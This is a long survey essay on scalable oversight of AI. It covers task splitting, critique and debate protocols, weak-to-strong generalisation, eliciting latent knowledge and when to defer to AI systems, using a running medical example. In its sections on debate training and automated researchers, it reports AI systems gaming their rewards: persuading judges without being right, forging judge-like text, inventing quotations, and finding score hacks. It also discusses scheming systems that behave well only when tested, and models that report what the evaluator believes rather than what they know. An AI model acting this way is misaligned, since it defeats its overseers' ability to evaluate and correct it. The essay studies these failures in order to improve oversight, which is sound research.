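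Besides the effects of training on approval, they give several reasons why mistakes in AI research may be harder to catch than mistakes in human research. AI agents may make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the system that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more papers than people can review carefully, and may use arguments that people can't follow.

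All of this could happen without the agents scheming. Since people may not get a second chance after a mistaken assessment, Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do this work reliably before anyone depends on it. They see two ways to teach it without relying on people's unaided approval. One is to train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. The other is to split the hard judgements into parts that are easier to supervise.

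Splitting a judgement into smaller questions can still leave some of them fuzzy. For example, part of a safety assessment might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether a new system is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, and getting it wrong could invalidate the whole assessment. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each smaller question clearly and correctly.

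Bowkis and colleagues answer their own objection by arguing that splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research. The number of parts also matters. Suppose people judge a whole question correctly 70% of the time, but judge each of its five parts correctly 90% of the time. If they need all five to be right and their errors are independent, they will reach the right conclusion only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. They would have to judge each part correctly about 93% of the time to match their original accuracy. Splitting works better when one wrong part doesn't overturn the conclusion, or when someone can check the parts against each other.

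### Ten studies and one assumption

Even if people judge every part well, they may combine the answers badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is safe but all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. If people treat the papers as independent, they will be too confident.

The effect can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model passes each study with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.45, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. Each pass is then twice as likely from a safe model. If the studies are independent, ten passes are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely from a safe model, so the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

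Now suppose all ten studies depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, unsafe models also pass with probability 0.9. The chance of danger after ten passes is then

(0.8 × 0.45¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.9¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.45¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.17.

| Studies passed | Chance of danger if independent | Chance of danger with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
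| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

Ten more studies of the same kind would hardly change the result, but one more study with the same pass rates that doesn't depend on the assumption would reduce the chance of danger from 17% to 9%. Whether the studies share an assumption therefore matters much more than how many there are. Someone checking them one at a time could easily miss this, because each of the ten might state its assumption openly and draw a reasonable conclusion from it.

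In practice, perhaps nobody knows which assumptions the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues add that papers can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them are correlated, and that these dependencies can change suddenly. For example, if a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible could become unreliable at once.

They point to a method from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also propose having an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could examine the new studies closely. But the score rewards agreement with the original research, so the new studies could repeat a false assumption shared by all the original papers and still score well.

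### Letting each expert rule things out

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, divide the checking among experts in different fields without splitting the question itself. A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. Suppose a question has *K* possible answers, each in a different expert's field. Researchers pick one expert at random and ask her only whether the correct answer is the one in her field. She usually says no, which rules out one option.

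Researchers can use these replies to estimate an AI system's accuracy without knowing the right answers. The ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones, so a system that answers wrongly will have chosen it one time in *K* − 1. If *q* is the share of these questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, its estimated accuracy is

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

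With four options and *q* = 0.9, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%.

Ruling out one option gives less information than identifying the right answer, so the method needs more labels. To match the precision of 100 labels that give the right answer, researchers need 100 × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) labels that each rule out one option, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the system's accuracy. That is about 386 labels in this example, but 7,100 with sixteen options and a system that is right 20% of the time.

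Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing exams, using the answer keys to simulate the experts. On one set of medical questions, 300 rejections gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7% for a small OpenAI model, the same as the accuracy calculated from the full answer key. On a broader exam, the estimates from 300 rejections had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across three runs. Combining the rejections with some right answers made the estimates more stable. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to choose between ways of organising several AI models on a task, and the chosen designs outperformed hand-designed ones.

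The simulated experts never made mistakes, but real ones would. With sixteen options, an error of one percentage point in *q* changes the estimated accuracy by 15 points. The method also needs a list of options that includes the right answer. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it may not apply to open-ended problems that are hard to turn into multiple-choice questions.

They suggest that some such problems can still be divided this way. When a software service fails, for example, the engineer responsible for each part can say whether that part is at fault. But two parts can each work properly and still fail together, and then every engineer could correctly rule out her own part. Similarly, a cancer specialist might find nothing wrong with the intensive chemotherapy, and the doctors running the trial might find nothing wrong with the trial, but the patient could still lose her place in the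 trial unless someone considered the two together.

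## Debate and critique as ways to expose omissions

If the cancer specialists and the trial doctors each look only at their own part of the case, the doctor could ask another AI system to act as a critic and list what they all left out. She would then check each item herself.

### Critique

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting. One described a medieval kingdom but left out that it was in a video game. Hired evaluators looked for flaws either alone or with eight critiques from a model trained to write them.

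Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide. Evaluators found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. The critiques barely changed the share of false alarms. The writers accepted 73% of the flaws reported by unaided evaluators and 71% of those reported by assisted evaluators.

Most of the model's critiques were about something the summary left out, and reports of missing content rose more than any other kind. This is good evidence that critics can expose omissions, at least when the evaluator can check the original text for what is missing. The doctor has no original text to check. In the discussion during Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, someone raised a further problem with planted flaws: an assistant might notice that somebody had altered the text without noticing what was wrong with it.

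A critic can also detect a flaw but fail to describe it. Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to detect flaws in summaries with their ability to describe them, and found no clear sign that the second was catching up as models grew. A critic might therefore rate the chemotherapy recommendation as poor without mentioning the trial, which would give the doctor a warning but no specific claim to check.

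Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar difficulty in a newer model. (RLAIF is training on an AI's judgements instead of people's.) The model learned to judge solutions to mathematics problems accurately when they rewarded it for correct verdicts, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing a weaker model of the correct verdict.

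In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models as critics to review code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid contractors did. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless, but they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

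More recent work has tried to reduce what evaluators must judge. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) deals with answers too difficult for anyone to assess as a whole, and has judges decide only whether one claimed flaw is real. They can do this without knowing how much the flaw matters. Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewer was also limited in this way, as it listed fatal flaws among minor ones.

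### Debate

If a critic invents a flaw, only the evaluator has a reason to question it, so debate adds another system that has a reason to do so. An audience member at Leike's talk often had to listen to physicists discuss quantum gravity without really understanding them, and described getting two of them to argue with each other.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game along these lines.

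1. Two AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss, and developers train both to win.

Suppose one debater recommends intensive chemotherapy and the other recommends the milder drug. The first debater says the patient can expect to live three months longer with chemotherapy. The second replies that chemotherapy would rule her out of the trial in the spring. The first answers that the trial accepts only patients with a certain mutation, which the patient doesn't have. If the second debater can't answer that, it concedes. The doctor can confirm the entry rule and the test result even without having thought of either before the debate.

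The payoff gives the opponent a reason to name the most damaging omission. Suppose the doctor would choose the milder drug with probability 0.3 if she had heard only about the three months, 0.4 if the opponent also mentioned nausea, and 0.8 if it mentioned the trial instead. If the opponent has one statement left, it does best to mention the trial. A single system trained on her approval would have no such reason to point out a weakness in its own recommendation. The doctor can also learn something from an able opponent's silence, because the opponent would probably have raised a serious omission if it had known of one and could have convinced her.

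All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They think experiments are needed to find out whether it holds in any particular setting.

In "AI safety via debate", debaters don't have to list every consideration. The paper compares a debate to a game of Go between strong players, in which one line of play is evidence about all the moves the players could have made. This approach is well suited to exposing a single decisive omission. It may work less well when a treatment adds three months of life but has ten small drawbacks that outweigh the benefit only together.

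### What optimal play can establish

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised debate in which a computer program *H* replaces the human judge. *H* must run in polynomial time, which is what "quickly" means in the definitions of P and NP. On its own, *H* can solve only problems in P, but it can settle problems in NP by checking answers that a system proposes.

Now add an opponent. One debater makes a claim *x* about the question *q*, the opponent replies with *y*, and *H* accepts or rejects the claim. The first debater can be sure of winning if

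∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

In a debate, there may be a claim that the judge would accept no matter what the opponent said. A recommendation with no serious omission is much like such a claim, since a doctor judging it would stand by it after hearing any objection. She can't go through every objection herself, so she relies on the opponent to pick the strongest.

If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe many of them are outside NP.

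Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle such a question. Suppose a debater claims that there are 50,847,535 primes below one billion, which is one too many. The debater must also say how many of them are below 500 million. At least one of the two halves must then have a wrong count, and the opponent says which. They keep halving the disputed range, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

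The theorem assumes that the debaters always find the best move, however much computing that takes, and that the judge makes no mistakes. It does not guarantee that training will produce such debaters, and Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy. Their debates also have to end in a claim that the judge can settle. The judge can settle a claim about the trial's entry rules, but not one about how much three months of life are worth to the patient.

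### Omissions that neither debater raises

Two debaters can overlook the same consideration, especially if they are copies of one model, as they often are in experiments. Suppose one debater overlooks the trial in 30% of such cases. If its opponent also overlooks it 30% of the time, independently, both miss it in 9% of cases. If the opponent is a copy that misses it in 90% of the cases where the first debater does, both miss it in 27% of cases, and the doctor can infer much less from the opponent's silence.

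A debater may also know about an omission and have no reason to mention it. Suppose the doctor asks two systems to argue for two different courses of intensive chemotherapy, either of which would rule the patient out of the trial. The trial would count equally against both courses, so neither debater would gain by mentioning it. In Irving and colleagues' game, a debater could recommend the milder drug and use the trial against its opponent, but it can't do so when someone else has chosen the two answers.

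### Obfuscated arguments

The prime-counting debate works only because the opponent can find the half with the wrong count. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which the opponent knows that an argument is false but can't find the mistake.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into, say, ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. One of these ten claims is false. The opponent has to guess which, and nine times out of ten it will challenge a true claim and appear to be wrong.

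According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments. In the doctor's case, a system might argue for chemotherapy in hundreds of steps. Its opponent might have good evidence that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to identify the faulty step.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposes a debate protocol in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing is limited. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, so they lose the advantage of examining only a small part of it.

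### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol keeps the debate short and no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks claims into smaller ones, while the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. The prover earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more this probability supports its answer.
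2. The prover says whether the probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. The protocol works out what those probabilities imply for the larger claim. If this differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains and the estimator loses.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 begin again with that claim. In the last round, a human verdict takes the place of the implied probability.

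Suppose the prover correctly claims that intensive chemotherapy is best for the patient, but the estimator gives this a probability of only 40%. The prover objects that this is too low and splits the claim into three: the treatment adds three months, the patient can tolerate it, and it rules out nothing she would value more. If the estimator gives these 95%, 90% and 95% and treats them as independent, its answers imply a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%, for the main claim. The estimator has contradicted itself by 41 points and is penalized. It could avoid the penalty by giving one of the smaller claims a low probability, but the prover could then choose that claim for the next round.

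Obfuscation is no longer a good strategy for the prover. In the example with the factors, the estimator rates the large number as almost certainly not prime. It assigns each of the ten smaller claims a 90% probability and specifies that exactly one of them is false. The prover has not located the factor either, so it will probably pick a true claim. The estimator's 90% is then only ten points too low, and the prover gains little.

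An honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one where a small chance of error in each part doesn't make the conclusion too likely to be wrong. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is the argument's sensitivity. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. The claim is false only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument with 50 steps that fails if any step fails has a ρ of 50, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 50% doubt about the conclusion.

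Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover earns at least a set average reward if its argument is stable and it can answer every part correctly. They also prove that for any prover, some estimator with somewhat more computing keeps the prover's average reward close to a level set by how often its answers are true. This second result, which protects against false arguments, doesn't require stability. The protocol may therefore reject a correct argument that isn't stable enough, but it shouldn't reward obfuscation.

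These guarantees hold on average over many questions. They also assume that the human verdict in the last round is right. For training to succeed, it must lead the systems to a particular equilibrium. Each extra part in a split raises the bound on the estimator's computation about eightfold, so the prover can use only a few parts at a time. The number of debates needed before training has a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10. Three co-authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

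The protocol isn't well suited to exposing omissions. The estimator can't bring up the trial and can only give a low probability to a claim such as "nothing else would change this choice", leaving the prover to defend it. That claim is false if even one of many possible considerations matters, so an argument for it that goes through them one by one is very unstable.

### Experiments with hidden evidence

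In some debate experiments, the debaters can see evidence that the judge can't. Debate can then help by revealing that evidence, even if the judge reasons no better than before. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, for example, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels, and the debaters, who knew the whole image, chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

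Several later teams tested debate with questions about long stories that the judge had not read in full. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better after hearing skilled human debaters than after hearing a single adviser, but they found no such advantage when GPT-4 was the debater. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

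Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. They conclude that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence, not from checking answers better. But finding evidence is a large part of exposing omissions. The doctor, for example, needs to hear about the trial more than she needs help reasoning about it.

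### Experiments in which the judge sees the problem

When the judge can see everything the debaters see, the results are less consistent. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller than in the hidden-story experiments, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the judge's macro-F1 score improved over a baseline in which it received only the proposer's defense of the solution. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

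| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Debate helped in three pairings, mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself and check less. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

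Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single critique therefore did about as well as a full debate and used fewer resources.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose the judges so that about half began with the wrong general belief. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had no special access to the answers, but they knew far more about the subjects than the judges did, so they could supply facts the judges lacked.

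People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among people who heard from a single adviser, who was assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started below chance, so random guessing would have raised its score to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are too small to rule out chance as the cause of the nine-point difference in final scores.

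Combining several people's answers by vote after a debate did better, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. Results with AI judges varied widely. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Training with an opponent

These experiments tested whether debate helps a judge, but Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way to train systems. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward rose as the judge's confidence in the solution fell.

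Without the critic, the model learned to persuade the judge without being right. Partway through training, almost every solution contained text written to look like it came from the judge or the critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between that and the 72.6% peak. The lasting accuracy may be more useful than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know to stop training at the peak.

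The critic also learned bad habits. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Against a still weaker judge, the critic made up quotations. Rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of a flaw encourages it to invent omissions as well as name real ones.

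### Weighing what the debaters raise

Even when a debater raises the right consideration, the judge has to give it the right weight. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories they had not read. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy.

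The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so switching which side used them changed verdicts by about 17 points. Liu and colleagues had kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. They also didn't test the tricks on people who heard from only one adviser, and those people might have been even easier to sway.

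A debater that names the trial may therefore lose to one that talks more impressively about survival. The doctor could protect herself to some extent by checking facts and ignoring style, but some disputes depend on things that neither debater can show her. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Similarly, if the debate depends on how much the patient values a clear head at home, someone has to ask the patient.

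## Trusting the system's judgement or keeping the judgement with people

Critique and debate still require a person to judge every case. A hospital that used a system for thousands of patients might have nobody with the time or knowledge to do that. The hospital could look for a way to train the system so that its unchecked judgement deserves trust. Or it could have people decide which considerations matter and leave the rest to the system.

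### Weak-to-strong generalisation

A model trained on much of what people have written about cancer may already have learned what makes a recommendation good. A doctor who marks recommendations as good or bad may then only need to show the model that she wants good ones, without teaching it medicine. In this way, a strong model could learn from a weaker supervisor and outperform that supervisor. This is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

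Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by putting a small language model in the supervisor's place.

1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Its score is the ceiling.

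They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the ceiling, set by a model trained on correct answers, is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, so the student has recovered 75% of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it. The ceiling can be well below 100%, as it is here.

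The original results come from models of the GPT-4 generation.

| Task | Gap recovered by simply training on the weak labels | Effect of the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, some on ethics and common sense | Often about half | Nearly 80% recovered |
| Chess puzzles | From almost nothing to over 40% | Clear improvement, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | Some improvement, still far from the ceiling |

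On the language tasks, the best method also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. On the chess puzzles, the best method used a series of models of increasing size, each supervising the next. No method worked on every task. The results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the closest of these tasks to judging what matters.

The student is trained to match the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data it should end up copying the supervisor perfectly. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap on the language tasks, but identifying that moment requires the correct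 answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that the main limits come from the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and that too much training makes the student fit the supervisor's errors.

Systematic errors are therefore the main danger here too. If doctors approve every recommendation that doesn't take into account trials at other hospitals, the student can learn that those trials don't matter.

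Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their experiment. First, future models will probably understand human behaviour well enough to imitate people's mistakes easily, while a large model may have learned little about the mistakes of a small one. Second, their models had seen plenty of human-level work on these tasks before the experiment, but a model can't learn from examples of superhuman work if nobody has produced any.

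### Agents that worked on the measure

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better methods. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, this time with two small open models as supervisor and student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000.

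Calculating that 0.97 required the correct answers. The agents did not have them, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score, so their choice of method still depended on the answers. They also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The researchers had predicted none of these, and after they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

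As a fairer test, the researchers applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding without redesigning them. The agents' best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers also tried a third method on a much larger commercial model, where it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspected they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge properly.

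In August 2026, Anthropic reported stronger evidence of transfer from a study in which agents searched for training methods to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. The best method improved scores on safety benchmarks, and the resulting model also behaved more safely in an audit that used longer conversations. Because the audit was a different kind of test, this result makes it less likely that the agents had only learned to satisfy the benchmarks. The method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

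### Training proxies

Developers who have no answer key for a task can train a system on a related task that has one. Bowkis and colleagues call these the true task and the training proxy. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is being honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A system that learns to predict these results may also learn what drives a model's behaviour. But if the tests measure honesty poorly, it may learn only to predict their results.

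For the doctor's problem, researchers could delete a decisive fact from old case records and train a system to ask for it. This would be easy to score, and a system that did it well might also notice missing facts in new cases. However, old records contain only what someone thought to write down. If nobody at the hospital had heard of trials like the one in the spring, the system would never practise asking about them.

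Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly measure whether skill carries over from checkable tasks to the true task without evaluating the true task, which people could not do. They think people could get around this either by understanding generalisation well enough to predict it or by getting better at evaluating the true task, for instance with scalable oversight. They don't count models' success at writing as evidence that skill carries over from checkable tasks, since people can judge writing directly.

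This is a strong objection to relying on a proxy alone, but developers could compromise by training on a proxy that is easy to measure and using a more laborious method to check a sample of the system's work on the true task. Suppose a panel of specialists spends a week on each of 50 recommendations and finds no decisive omission. If *p* is the share of recommendations with a decisive omission the panel would find, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which is below 5% for any *p* above about 6%. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 300 recommendations. Even then, the result would not cover omissions that the panel would miss.

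### Getting a system to report what it knows

If the system knows about the trial, getting it to say so may be enough. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses the predictions to choose actions that seem to lead to good results. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was happening. The model may in some sense "know" about the tampering, but the footage does not show it. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* lists training such a model to report what it knows as an open problem.

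The obvious approach is to ask the model questions, have people mark the answers, and train it towards those marked correct. Two different ways of answering would do well. The model could report what it knows, or it could work out what the evaluator would believe and report that. Burns and colleagues call the second the "human simulator" failure. The table shows how a doctor would mark each way of answering if she asked whether intensive chemotherapy rules anything out.

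| Situation | Model reports what it knows | Model reports what the doctor would believe |
|---|---|---|
| It rules out a trial, and she knows | "Yes", marked correct | "Yes", marked correct |
| It rules out a trial, and she doesn't know | "Yes", marked wrong | "No", marked correct |
| It rules out nothing, and she knows | "No", marked correct | "No", marked correct |

If the doctor marking the answers is wrong about a share *e* of the questions, a model that always knows and reports the truth scores 1 − *e*, while a model that perfectly simulates her scores 1. Removing every question she might get wrong only brings both scores to 1, so her marks alone never favour the honest model.

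When different ways of answering score equally well, which one the model learns depends partly on which is easier to learn. In early experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models tended to do better when their supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. That is not very reassuring here, because language models are trained on a lot of text about how doctors think, so a doctor's beliefs may be easy for them to predict.

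Honest reporting would be a major advance, but it covers only the information the system has. KataGo's network often rated a win as almost certain just before losing a ring of stones, so even an honest report of its estimate would have been wrong. The system also needs information about what the doctor and the patient care about to identify what else might change the doctor's decision.

### When to defer to a system

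In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith considers handing AI safety research to systems about as good at it as the best human researchers. He sets three conditions. People must be able to evaluate the research well enough. The systems must not be scheming, or people must be able to get good, safe work from them anyway. The project must have enough time, data, computing power and effort.

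People can evaluate research by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because she doubts that the suspect could invent such a story. The second reason would fail if the suspect were superintelligent, even though the story would be just as detailed. Similarly, the doctor's confidence in a well-argued recommendation depends on what she knows about the system that wrote it.

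Carlsmith would accept evidence about the process when people can't judge the work directly. Suppose people can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it did well, they would have some evidence about how a system trained on both levels would do on level 3. He would also use tools that examine a model's internal reasoning, and experiments in which non-experts try to reproduce known results with a system that has never seen those results. People could still review the research and step in when they saw a problem.

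He is most optimistic about work that people can test with experiments or formal proofs, and expects systems to help with the rest by running large numbers of experiments on oversight methods. People cannot use experiments or proofs to test how to weigh three months of life against a clear head at home.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* goes further and considers letting AI systems do virtually all the work of making their successors safe, including the strategic decisions. It aims for systems whose judgement is competitive with that of top human experts, including in thinking of important considerations. Such systems could improve their own judgement and that of their successors. The article assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, because a scheming system could behave well during tests and badly at other times.

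After that, Redwood Research would rely mainly on tests of behaviour. Developers could give a system problems from fields that people understand better, or have it try to reproduce unpublished research. They could also let it run a long project on its own, as a trial of deference, before the decisions become dangerous.

One of the proposed tests would show whether a system repeats its supervisors' mistakes. Developers would train versions of it under weaker supervision and see how much worse they became. A hospital, for example, could train one version on the approval of family doctors, another on the approval of cancer specialists, and a third on the approval of specialists who had a list of every open trial. A stronger panel would then count each version's decisive omissions. If the omission rates were 4%, 3% and 3%, the quality of supervision would hardly matter. If they were 20%, 10%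 and 5%, the system would be omitting much of what its supervisors overlooked, and the third version would probably still omit what the best supervisors had missed.

According to the article, such tests probably won't give strong assurance. It recommends deferring to a system when this seems better than the alternatives, which could be the case even when the risk is still very high, if time is running out. Its author guesses that systems with a good enough start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over other dangers, but no experiment supports that figure. The article also discusses partial deference, in which people keep making the strategic decisions until they have reason to trust a system with those too.

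A hospital is under less pressure and can ask for better evidence. It would not be enough to show that the system makes fewer errors than the doctor, because its errors could be more harmful. Suppose the doctor picks the worse treatment for 20% of patients and the system does so for 15%. If the system's mistakes do more than a third more harm on average than the doctor's, the patients are better off with the doctor. Overlooking a trial that could save a patient's life might easily do that much more harm than misjudging her tolerance for nausea.

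### Leaving people to decide what matters

People could instead decide what matters and leave the rest to the system, much as Dawes had people choose the variables and a formula combine them.

This can work well for questions about what a patient wants. In the earlier example, drug A gives a better chance of survival than drug B (95% against 93%) but a 30% chance of a lasting tremor. The system doesn't need to know how bad a tremor would be for this patient. If a tremor lowers her utility by *w*, the drugs are equally good when

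0.95 − 0.30*w* = 0.93,

so *w* is about 0.067, or one fifteenth. The doctor can ask the patient whether she would accept a risk of death higher than 1 in 15 to be certain of avoiding a tremor. If she would, drug B is better for her. The system has calculated where the choice changes, and the patient has decided which side of that line she is on.

Another option is to divide the work by the AI's confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that, in fact-checking, using the AI's ratings when it was confident and people's when it wasn't gave better results than relying on either alone. To see why, suppose an AI is confident on 80 of 100 questions and gets 95% of those right, but only 60% of the other 20. It scores 88 alone. If people get 75% of the other 20 right, the combination scores 91. Dividing the work this way doesn't help much with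 omissions, because overlooking the trial wouldn't itself lower a system's confidence.

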